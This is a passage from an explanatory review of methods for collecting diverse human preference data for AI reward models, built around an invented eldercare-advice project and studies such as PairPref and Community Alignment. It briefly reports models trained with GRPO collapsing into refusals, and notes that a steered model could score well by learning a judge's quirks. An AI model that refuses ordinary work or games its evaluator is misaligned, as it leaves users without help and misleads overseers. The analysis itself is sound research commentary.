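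Σ p(z) · |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum measures errors in the model's scores within each situation, and the second measures errors in its estimate of how likely each situation is. Suppose that people who send this prompt are equally likely to have a clear-minded father or one with dementia. For a clear-minded father, the true score difference is 2 in favour of carers, and the model estimates it correctly. For a father with dementia, the true difference is 1.5 in favour of a residential home, but the model estimates 1. The model also estimates that 80 per cent of the fathers have clear minds.

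The true average difference is then 0.25 in favour of carers, while the model's figure is 1.4. Of the 1.15 error, 0.25 comes from errors within situations and 0.9 from the wrong guess about the fathers. The two parts add up exactly in this example, but in other cases they can partly cancel. The organisers would gain more here from asking about the father's memory than from collecting more comparisons. Pitis and colleagues hypothesise that this is also a better use of annotators' time when prompts are ambiguous.

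A more detailed context makes it easier to judge which answer is preferred, but harder to guess the context itself. In the extreme case, the context names the preferred answer, so no judgment is needed, but guessing that context is as hard as the original problem.

#### Data in which every preference reverses

The Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset was built to test whether models can judge within a given context. It is based on about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two good answers and two reasonable criteria, each favouring a different answer. It then wrote a short scenario for each criterion, implying the criterion without stating it. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one scenario involves a nutrition class and the other a business competition.

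Automatic filtering left 10,167 such pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. A model that ignores the context can get only half of the test cases right, because each preference appears once in each direction. The researchers judged 100 cases of each type without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97 per cent of the labels for criteria and 95 per cent for scenarios.

| Model | No context | With a criterion | With a scenario |
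|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on the new data | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

All four models used the context, but the three without special training did much better when the context was a criterion than when it was a scenario. Users are more likely to describe a situation than to name a criterion for a good answer, so the scenario column is closer to ordinary use.

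The trained model's near-perfect results are on data similar to its training data. On a separate set of ambiguous comparisons by other researchers, training raised its accuracy from 68 to 79 per cent. The researchers also tested it on 1,000 real votes from LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, which don't include the voter's context. The trained model predicted 77.2 per cent of them correctly with no context and 78.1 per cent with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the answers. When GPT-4 was also given the person's choice, the figure rose to 90.9 per cent, but a context written that way can reveal the choice. Guessing the context from the prompt and answers alone therefore improved predictions very little, which is a reason to ask people for their context.

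Models sometimes ignored the context. When the researchers added an instruction to reward bad answers, the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model still chose the originally preferred answer in 86.5 per cent of cases on one dataset.

A description of a person could also serve as context across many prompts. The trained model matched the choices of five invented users 53 per cent of the time with no description, 76 per cent with a profile inferred from 32 of a user's choices, and 80 per cent with the user's actual profile. GPT-4 Turbo both made the choices and inferred the profiles, so the test may be easier than one with people. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic, mostly English, single-turn data limit the practical value of their work, and call for human data with recorded contexts.

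### Three ways to collect the situation

The cheapest design is to ask participants what they had in mind. After choosing between the two answers, each could say whether they assumed the father was safe alone at night. Open questions may also bring up facts the organisers hadn't thought of, such as a neighbour with a key. As with written reasons, people may supply an assumption afterwards to justify their choice. Because participants also pick their own assumptions, the data would mix the effect of the situation with that of the person. For example, someone whose mother had dementia may be more likely to assume the father has it too and, for other reasons, to favour residential homes.

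In live conversations, such as those in PRISM, participants can ask about their own lives, and the software stores every turn. They don't have to imagine a situation, but they know much more about their own than they type. For example, a woman may prefer home care because her father spent a month in a residential home and hated it, but never mention this. A few fixed questions at the end of each conversation would recover some of these facts. However, real situations rarely repeat, so organisers can't easily see how other people would judge the same one.

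The third design varies the situation experimentally. The organisers of the invented project could write 25 prompts and vary three facts in each: whether the father has dementia, whether he lives alone, and whether the family can pay for daily care. Each fact has two options, so each prompt has 8 versions, which makes 200 items. The project's 24,000 judgments would provide 120 per item, or 60 per item from each country. Each participant would judge 20 of the 25 prompts, seeing one randomly chosen version of each.

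Because chance decides who sees which version, a difference between versions is due to the changed facts and not to the kind of person who imagines them. For a single prompt in one country, the 95 per cent margins of error are:

| Question | Judgments | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| How many people choose home care in one version? | 60 | ±13 |
| How far apart are two versions? | 60 and 60 | ±18 |
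| How much does dementia matter, averaged over the other facts? | 240 and 240 | ±9 |
| Does dementia matter more if he lives alone? | Four groups of 120 | ±18 |

These figures assume random sampling and evenly split answers. The design measures the average effect of one fact fairly well, because every judgment of a prompt contributes to it, but measures the effects of combinations of facts much less well. A fourth fact would double the number of items to 400 and leave 30 judgments per item in each country.

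Organisers also can't tell from randomly assigned versions which individuals would change their minds. Suppose 80 per cent choose home care for a clear-minded father and 40 per cent for one with dementia. Perhaps 40 per cent would switch to a residential home and nobody would switch the other way, or perhaps 60 per cent would switch to a residential home and 20 per cent to home care. To distinguish these possibilities, organisers have to show some participants both versions, preferably well separated, because people who notice the change may try to react to it.

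The factorial design covers only facts the organisers thought to vary, and participants still judge an imagined father. A small pilot of live conversations with family carers would help the organisers choose which three facts to vary. They could then spend most of the budget on the experiment and include an optional question about anything else the participant assumed.

### Where a stored preference stops applying

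An accurate record of a preference can still mislead a model if it omits the situations in which the preference doesn't apply. A man who likes very spicy food may not want it when sharing a bowl with someone who can't eat it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether current models recognise such limits, using 1,227 pairs of situations built from 45 preferences. The stored preference and the request are the same within each pair, but the preference fits only one of the situations. The differences involve companions, occasion, time, the person who benefits, the user's role, resources, physical state and emotional state.

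Eight models took the test in two forms. In the selection form, they chose from the same four replies in both situations, and a pair counted as a success only if both choices were suitable. Success rates ranged from 23.6 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In the generation form, the models wrote their own answers, and both were suitable in only 3.6 to 18.3 per cent of pairs. The models used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs.

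In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. In one of them, he has only enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply from the list each time, but when it wrote its own answer to the low-credit case, it advised him to skip the urn and walk to another shop. A stricter prompt helped some models. GPT-6 Astra's success rate when writing its own answers rose from 17.9 to 26.8 per cent.

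The generation figures are less reliable than the selection figures. Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which a model covered both possibilities without choosing. Another language model scored the rest, and no person checked its scores. Two annotators checked 200 of the situation pairs after the researchers had revised more than half of them. Both agreed with the original labels for 180 pairs and chose the reverse for 16. Labelling errors on that scale would not explain why models failed on more than 80 per cent of pairs, but the check did not cover the automatic scoring.

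The test gave models preferences in their input rather than training them on preferences, but it suggests that collectors shouldn't rely on a model to infer when a preference doesn't apply. They need examples of the same person setting the preference aside.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability with style preferences, such as jokes, emojis and nicknames. It combined 10 invented users, each with five preferences, with 39 formal writing tasks, such as a letter to a tax official. GPT-5.2 used 87 per cent of the preferences that suited the task but also 41 per cent of those that didn't. Gemini 3 Pro used 89 per cent and 86 per cent. An instruction to be selective cut the use of unsuitable preferences to 22 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 13 per cent for Gemini. This effect is much larger than in PairPref, possibly because "no jokes in official letters" is an easier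 rule than one a model must infer from the credit left on a wristband.

To get reliable labels, Yoon and colleagues kept only cases where all three annotators, who were also benchmark authors, agreed on whether a preference was appropriate. This removed 5.7 per cent of the candidate preferences. The researchers had also cut the list of tasks from 49 to 39, leaving out those where the right tone depends on culture or personal relationships, such as a message to an ex-partner about shared responsibilities.

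The filter makes a model's mistakes easier to interpret, but it removes cases in which people disagree about whether a preference should apply. If 70 per cent of a population considers a preference appropriate, three randomly chosen people will all agree only 37 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). With an even split, they will still all agree 25 per cent of the time, and the case will enter the benchmark as if it were undisputed.

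Messages between siblings about a parent's care resemble the discarded message to an ex-partner, so the invented project would lose many of the cases it was meant to study if it adopted the unanimity rule. For each version of the prompt, its organisers should ask participants in both countries whether the father's wish to stay at home should decide the matter, and store every answer separately.

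## Choosing prompts and candidate answers that reveal disagreement

In the invented project, some participants would want the father to move in with his daughter (answer C). If the organisers offer only visiting carers (A) and a residential home (B), these people have to pick the one they dislike less, and their records look the same as those of people who wanted A or B.

Recruiting more participants wouldn't help, because the Bradley–Terry loss for this prompt contains only the gap r(A) − r(B), so any value of r(C) fits the data equally well. The reward model will still score C based on patterns from other prompts. But if no prompt in the collection offers an answer in which relatives take a parent in, that score doesn't reflect anyone's preference. DPO has the same limitation.

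An answer that rarely comes up is almost as hard to learn about. Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling a model several times independently, with a temperature setting that controls how random each word choice is. If the model gives C in 4 per cent of its answers, a set of four will include it only 15 per cent of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but developers can't learn this from the data if the model hardly ever writes the religious reply.

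### What 15,000 people chose

The researchers, most of them at Meta, presented their study at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They wanted to know whether models' usual answers cover the range of people's preferences.

They began with about 200 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. These participants chose between prepared answers, described an alternative if none suited them, and wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. The researchers used the results to decide which differences in values to test on a larger scale. They concentrated on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey:

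- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions.

For the main survey, the researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or help talking to one's mother. Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrote short answers from different perspectives, and the researchers picked three for each prompt, one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced. A fourth option was the model's default answer. About 70 per cent of the prompts varied along the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

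The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each person judged 20 of the prompts. The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

People's averages followed a similar pattern in all five countries, clustering around the balanced score but spreading widely in every direction. Most of the variation was therefore within countries. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The organisers of the invented project shouldn't assume that opinions on elderly care will divide mainly by country.

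#### What the 41 per cent figure means

The researchers then had 21 models answer each of the same prompts 20 times. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one and scored it on the same scale. In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

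The English answers matched only 41 per cent of human preference scores. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. It therefore measures how many people's values lean roughly as far as the models' do, not how many people liked the models' answers.

Participants chose the default Llama answer 61 per cent of the time in the US, 53 per cent in Italy, 51 per cent in France, 45 per cent in Brazil and 35 per cent in India. The researchers left these choices out of the main analysis because, they explain, the default answer was usually secular-rational or self-expression in tone, so people often had two options on that side and only one on the other. When they put the choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values, and scores on the traditional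 dimension remained balanced.

Leaving out the default makes sense when comparing the appeal of different values, but it means that the 41 per cent figure ignores more than half of Americans' choices and rests on few choices per person. Each participant judged about 14 prompts on the two main dimensions, or 7 on each if they divided equally. An American who picked the default at the average rate would have about 3 scored choices per dimension. If they picked at random among the other three answers, their average score would have a standard deviation of 0.24, so random clicking could also scatter people in every direction. Each model's average covers more prompts, which by itself makes it vary less. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that models lean one way than of how many people have a settled preference for the other.

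### How similar models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Artificial Hivemind* that sampling from several models adds less variety than developers might expect. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions based on real users' messages, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They compared the answers using embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means two lists point in the same direction.

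For 79 per cent of the questions, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated questions, which had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same question share a subject and often a style, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the reported similarity remains after a fairer comparison. The current version of *Artificial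 Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Neither study compared models with people, so it's unclear whether people's answers would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river, which people have done since antiquity. The models also gave rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. A collector needs a way to get such answers into the candidate set.

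### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues generate the candidate answers together, so that including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. For the father's case, it would work as follows:

1. The organisers send the daughter's question to one model and ask for four answers that "represent diverse values", with a marker at the start of each.
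2. The model writes all four in a single reply. Because it has the earlier answers in view, it is less likely to recommend visiting carers again after doing so once.
3. The organisers split the reply at the markers and show participants four separate answers.

The instruction doesn't say which values to include. When the researchers sampled four answers independently from GPT-4o for the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four answers together, one welcomed the break, one offered to talk through the task, one suggested starting with five minutes of work, and one said that life isn't all about productivity.

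On average across models, the share of four-answer sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one expressing survival values rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase coverage, because choosing words more randomly does not necessarily change the values an answer expresses.

Avoiding repetition can't account for all of this increase. If an answer has probability q on each independent draw, it appears in 1 − (1 − q)⁴ of sets. Spreading the same answers as evenly as possible would put it in at most 4q of sets, capped at 100 per cent. That is never more than 1.46 times the first figure, so spreading alone could have raised coverage of traditional values from 15 to at most about 22 per cent. The instruction must also have made the models write traditional answers more often. The mix of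 candidate answers therefore reflects the instruction and doesn't show how common each view is among people.

The method still missed traditional values in 40 per cent of sets and survival values in 47 per cent. Collectors should also check which positions the answers take, because different wording can hide the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. All five made the answers' embeddings less similar. The most effective rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 per cent, but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. Their prompts asked for one answer at a time, so the study didn't test generating several together.

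The quality of the candidate answers also matters, so the researchers picked sets for the survey that seemed equally plausible. Without this check, the survey might include a model-written caricature of a traditional answer. Participants with traditional values would reject it, and the data would understate support for their view.

### Training on more varied answers

To find out whether varied candidates help a model learn, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They prepared three sets of candidate answers:

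- independent samples from Llama 3.3;
- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models;
- answers that Llama 3.3 generated together.

The GPT-4o judge then acted as a person with one fixed preference. In one run, it always chose the most traditional of the four answers.

The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. Prompting put ten examples of preferred answers in the model's input. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the chosen answers, while DPO also used the rejected ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, had the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Both DPO and GRPO started from the model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

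The judge then compared the steered model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50 per cent means no change towards the target value. The table shows the results for the larger model, first with the answers from 21 models and then with those generated together.

| Target value | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 50% → 56% | 51% → 55% | 52% → 64% | 50% → 55% |
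| Traditional | 52% → 59% | 54% → 71% | 53% → 82% | 59% → 79% |
| Self-expression | 56% → 86% | 54% → 70% | 62% → 87% | 50% → 64% |
| Survival | 52% → 53% | 60% → 78% | 60% → 85% | 62% → 88% |

The researchers say that fine-tuning, including with DPO and GRPO, raised win rates from close to chance to around 70–90 per cent. This is a fair summary of most results, but six of the 24 across both models were between 55 and 64 per cent, five of them for secular-rational values. Answers from 21 models also did somewhat better than chance for survival values, at 60 to 65 per cent. The paper reports improvements for every method and value, but prompting the smaller model towards survival values was the one exception, with win rates of 43 per cent for the jointly generated answers and 49 per cent for those from 21 models.

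The GRPO comparison is less reliable than the others because the penalty for moving away from the starting model varied. Some models trained on the ordinary, less varied answers collapsed into refusals or replied "no" to almost everything, so the researchers strengthened the penalty. For the larger model and survival values, it was 0.4 with ordinary answers and 0.05 with jointly generated ones, which may explain part of the difference in win rates. The DPO penalty didn't vary in this way, and the DPO results also favoured joint generation.

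#### Objections to the training comparison

The same judge chose the training answers and scored the trained models, so a model could do well by learning the judge's quirks. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge matched their labels about 86 per cent of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78 per cent for survival versus self-expression.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the judge was the same for all three sets of answers. Even if its choices misrepresented traditional values, they reflected some preference, and the experiment tested whether a model could learn that preference from each set. This is a good defence of the comparison, but the training used no human choices, so it doesn't show how well the method works with people, who are less consistent and care about more than one value at a time.

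Some of the gain may also come from models stating their perspective. In one example, a model steered with jointly generated answers began its reply about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective". A judge looking for secular-rational values could reward that phrase even if the advice had hardly changed. When the researchers later collected answers for people to judge, they told the model to avoid such openings.

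Another objection is that two dimensions can't represent all human values. The researchers agree, but argue that preference data should at least allow a model to learn differences this broad, so failure on them is a serious problem. They concede that their positive result is weaker, because success on two dimensions doesn't show that joint generation helps with other values. They point to examples such as the procrastination answers, which differ in ways the two dimensions don't capture. For the invented project, the relevant differences might be about duty to parents, privacy or money, and the organisers would have to test those separately.

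### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers used joint generation to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In each comparison, a participant chose one of four answers. The first turn of a conversation had three jointly generated answers and one default answer, and in later turns all four were jointly generated. About 66 per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44 per cent of all comparisons include the participant's written explanation of their choice.

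The median participant completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, so the dataset contains much more information about each person than PRISM does. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Ten judgments can reveal disagreement but give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides. Even in a random sample of ten, an even split has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

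The dataset's annotators were a different group from the survey's 15,000 participants. A data-labelling company recruited them and paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They all needed some English, because the instructions and written explanations were in English. In India, 69 per cent of the annotators were men and 74 per cent were aged 18 to 34. In the US, 77 per cent had a degree or other post-secondary qualification. The survey's representative sample is therefore not evidence that the dataset represents these countries.

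Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They had planned to match people who use generative AI in each country on age, gender, education and ethnicity, but found it hard to get the people they invited to finish the work. Many participants over 55 needed help by video call. The researchers added a second wave of recruitment and identified subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They warn users not to treat these subsets, which don't match the population on education or political views, as fully representative. They still call the dataset the "most representative" of its kind in the abstract, but this is true only in comparison with other datasets.

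### Fixed prompts or participants' own

Community Alignment's participants started with prepared prompts and then wrote their own. Jiang and colleagues used a third source, messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. They selected 26,070 open-ended questions from 37,426 short English messages. For 50 of these questions, they had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers.

| Source of prompts | What the data can show | Main weakness |
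|---|---|---|
| Prepared by the organisers | How many people disagree about the same answers | Participants may not care about the question |
| Written by participants | What people want when the question is their own | Usually only one person judges each set of answers |
| Taken from other users' messages | How people divide over questions that someone really asked | Participants don't know the user's situation |

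A model can answer a participant's own question badly in ways that a prepared prompt would not reveal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people in their survey might have used different criteria for questions of their own.

Organisers who prepare prompts also decide which disagreements can appear in the data. Llama 3.3 wrote Community Alignment's 1,146 English prompts, which translators then put into the other languages. The instructions excluded politics, human rights, and mental and physical health, among other subjects. They might have excluded the question about a father's falls, and they probably excluded many of the questions people disagree about most.

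Within those limits, the researchers favoured the kinds of request that had divided people most in the survey. This is a sensible way to spend a budget, but a dataset of contested questions overstates how much people disagree in general. Small pilots are also unreliable at finding contested questions. If opinion on a prompt divides 80/20, a pilot of ten people will still split 6–4, 5–5 or 4–6 about 12 per cent of the time. The organisers of the invented project could choose most of their prompts for disagreement and draw the rest at random from questions that carers actually ask. The random prompts would let them estimate how often people disagree.

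#### When the most efficient pairs are the wrong ones

Methods that save on annotation can work against this aim. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects answers to each prompt from 30 models and predicts each answer's quality and how uncertain that prediction is. Its two new methods then favour pairs of answers that probably differ greatly in quality. A large language model picks the better answer in each pair, and the quality predictor learns from the results before the next batch. The researchers report that this matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the data.

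The method assumes a single quality score for everyone. It would favour a pair in which one answer gives the daughter a sound plan and the other is vague or wrong, and nearly all participants would agree on which is better. Training a pluralistic model requires pairs that are about equally good but reflect different values, such as a careful case for visiting carers and a careful case for moving in together. A system that predicts only average quality might score such pairs as uninformative because their predicted scores are close.

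Jiang and colleagues also found that scores from reward models and language-model judges correlated less well with average human ratings when answers were similar in quality or people disagreed about them. Part of this drop is statistical, since correlations tend to shrink when the items compared differ less. Even so, it's risky to use a reward model to choose which answers people judge.

Before finalising the candidate answers, the organisers of the invented project could follow Meta's first small study and let people describe what is missing. They might show the father's case to 50 people in each country, with three or four answers and space to propose another. If 5 per cent of people in a country favour an option the organisers have overlooked, and all of them would write it down, there is a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that at least one of the 50 will propose it. The organisers could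 then have a model write a full answer for each new proposal, and ask someone who supports the proposal to check that the answer argues for it well.

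## Comparisons, ratings and written reasons

The organisers of the invented project must decide what to ask participants about the candidate answers. Suppose two participants read the daughter's question about her father, and both prefer visiting carers and a fall alarm (answer A) to a residential home. One says the father has a right to live as he likes, even if he falls again. The other says he can no longer judge what is safe, and that with carers and an alarm somebody will be watching him every day.

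Their choices produce identical records. But if the father in a later prompt refuses to wear the alarm, the first participant would want his daughter to accept that, and the second would want her to overrule him. A model could not predict this disagreement from the two choices alone. Further choices by the same people might eventually reveal it, but a one-sentence explanation from each participant is enough to show it immediately.

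### What each format records

| Format | What the participant does | What the record shows | How it can enter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two answers | The order of those two | One comparison |
| Best of four | Picks one answer | The winner, but not the order of the other three | Three comparisons |
| Full ranking of four | Puts all the answers in order | The order of every pair | Six comparisons, or one formula for the whole order |
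| Numerical rating | Gives each answer a number | Order, ties and the apparent size of each gap | A number for the reward model to predict, or comparisons worked out from the numbers |
| Separate qualities | Gives several numbers per answer | What the participant thinks each answer does well | One score per quality, which the developer then weights |
| Written reason | Explains the choice | Considerations the organisers may not have thought of | Text or coded labels stored with the choice |

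Reading takes up much of the time in the first four formats. The median answer in PRISM is 57 words long, which takes about 14 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A pair takes about half a minute to read, and a set of four about a minute. Picking the best of four therefore gives three comparisons instead of one for twice the reading.

Writing reasons takes longer than comparing or rating. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of harm ratings, people wrote about 60 words per item and spent about 200 seconds on each. At that pace, explaining all 20 judgments in the invented project would take about 67 minutes, which exceeds the project's total budget of one hour. Explaining 5 of them would take about 17 minutes.

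A developer can train on a full ranking of four answers by treating it as three choices: the best of the four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two. At each step, the probability of the chosen answer is e^r for that answer divided by the sum of e^r for all the answers still available. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Training a reward model on ratings requires a different loss from training on comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) rescaled ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 and trained a reward model to minimise (σ(f) − a)², where f is the model's score and a is the rescaled rating. If half the participants rate an answer 7 and half rate it 1, the best prediction is 0.5, the same as if everyone had rated it 4.

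Ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale, so one person's 60 can mean the same as another's 85. Subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings removes these differences, but it also removes any real differences in how much people care. If a person has rated only two answers differently, the adjusted ratings are always the same distance apart, regardless of the original gap.

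Ratings of separate qualities could distinguish the two participants who chose A, but only if participants also rate how important each quality was to their choice. Both might agree that A respects the father's wishes and keeps him fairly safe, and disagree only about which of these matters. PRISM therefore asked people how well their preferred answer did on each of seven qualities and how much each quality mattered in choosing it.

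Seven ratings contain less information than seven independent measures would. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM and found that models people saw as strong on one quality were usually seen as strong on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. People also rewarded features the survey never mentioned, such as length. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, and people tended to see longer answers as more factual. These are associations, since nobody varied length experimentally, but a developer who trains on ratings of factual quality may partly be training for length.

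### Ties, bad pairs and strength of preference

People often use a tie option when they have one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7 per cent of votes in its chatbot comparisons were ties and another 17.0 per cent were "both are bad". People declared ties in 14 to 18 per cent of the 13,952 comparisons of arguments described in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), depending on which quality they were judging.

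A tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, that each is good in its own way, or that the participant can't tell. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws were 1.37 times as common for very easy questions and 1.35 times as common for highly objective ones, and suggests that draws reflect the question more than whether the models are equally good. The father's case is neither easy nor objective, so a tie there may well mean something else, and the organisers would have to ask participants what they meant by it.

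A separate "both bad" option matters because Bradley–Terry scores measure only the gaps between answers. When participants pick the less dreadful of two dreadful answers, the record looks the same as a choice between two excellent ones. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, human judges still picked a winner in 53 per cent of the comparisons where they had marked both answers as containing made-up content. But the standard for "both bad" can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* attributes part of a rise in these votes to measured changes in prompts, models and interface, and the rest to pickier voters.

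Developers can handle ties in training in at least three ways. Suppose 600 of the invented project's 1,200 participants choose A, 300 choose B and 300 see no difference.

| Treatment of the 300 ties | Score gap in favour of A |
|---|---|
| Drop them, leaving 600 against 300 | 0.69 |
| Count each as half a vote for A and half for B | 0.51 |
| Give ties their own probability | 0.55 |

Bansal and colleagues dropped ties from the data for their comparison-based reward model. Another common method is to count each tie as two half votes, but this gives the same result as forcing the 300 people who chose a tie to pick a response and having them split evenly. The reward model therefore learns nothing from the option of a tie.

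The third treatment uses a formula that *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts for DPO. Write d for the score gap and α for a number that sets how common ties are:

P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α), P(tie) = the remainder

With d and α both at 0.55, the formula gives 50, 25 and 25 per cent. A model trained this way can predict how many people will see no difference between two answers, but not which people, because it uses the same α for everyone.

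Forcing a choice also makes a slight preference look like a strong one, but a rating scale can miss slight preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared people's choices with earlier ratings of the same answers on a five-point scale. The two were strongly correlated overall (0.90), but in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer.

A strength scale, from "much better" through "no difference" to "much worse", records which response a person prefers and by how much. A developer could then train on a slight preference for A as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, instead of 1 and 0, which sets a target gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, between the two responses' scores. But 100 people who all slightly prefer A would then produce the same total as 70 who firmly prefer A and 30 who firmly prefer B, so the dataset needs to keep the original answers alongside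 any numbers calculated from them.

### When ratings and choices conflict

Bansal and colleagues ran what is now the historical test of whether ratings and choices agree. They had Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then worked out which answer in each pair had the higher rating and checked whether it was also the one chosen. The results for 500 human comparisons were:

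| | Chose "equal" | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equally | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Rated the first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Rated the second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Comparisons conflicted with ratings in 59.4 per cent of cases for humans and 58 per cent for GPT-3.5. People chose the answer with the lower rating in only 14.2 per cent of their comparisons. In the other conflicts, one format gave a tie and the other a preference.

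It isn't clear how much of this conflict the formats caused. The researchers also compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and choices in the table agree 63.1 per cent of the time, so changing the format seems to produce about as much conflict as changing the annotator. This check is rough because the two comparisons may combine people's labels differently. A cleaner test would have the same people answer twice in each format, to show how often they contradict themselves when the format stays the same.

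The researchers found that conflicts were more common when the two answers were close in perceived quality. They suggest that people then decide by whichever feature stands out. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one, while those rating it marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions. According to the paper's abstract, however, ratings favor denser answers, so the direction of this effect remains uncertain.

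The format people used to judge answers also affected how the trained models compared. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, Alpaca alone won 33.9 per cent of the time, the ratings-based picks 39.2 per cent and the choice-based picks 45.1 per cent. When people rated the answers, the ratings-based picks gained 5 points over Alpaca alone and the choice-based picks gained 4.3. The choice-based picks no longer had a clear lead, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to show that the ratings-based picks were better.

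There appears to be no published repeat of this experiment with newer models. The high correlation in *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that ratings and choices can agree fairly well overall. Its many preferences between equally rated answers fit the finding that close pairs cause most of the conflict between ratings and choices. Pluralistic projects deliberately collect close pairs, so they should expect more conflict than projects that compare good answers with bad ones. If the organisers of the invented project train on choices, they should also evaluate the result with ratings.

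### What written reasons add

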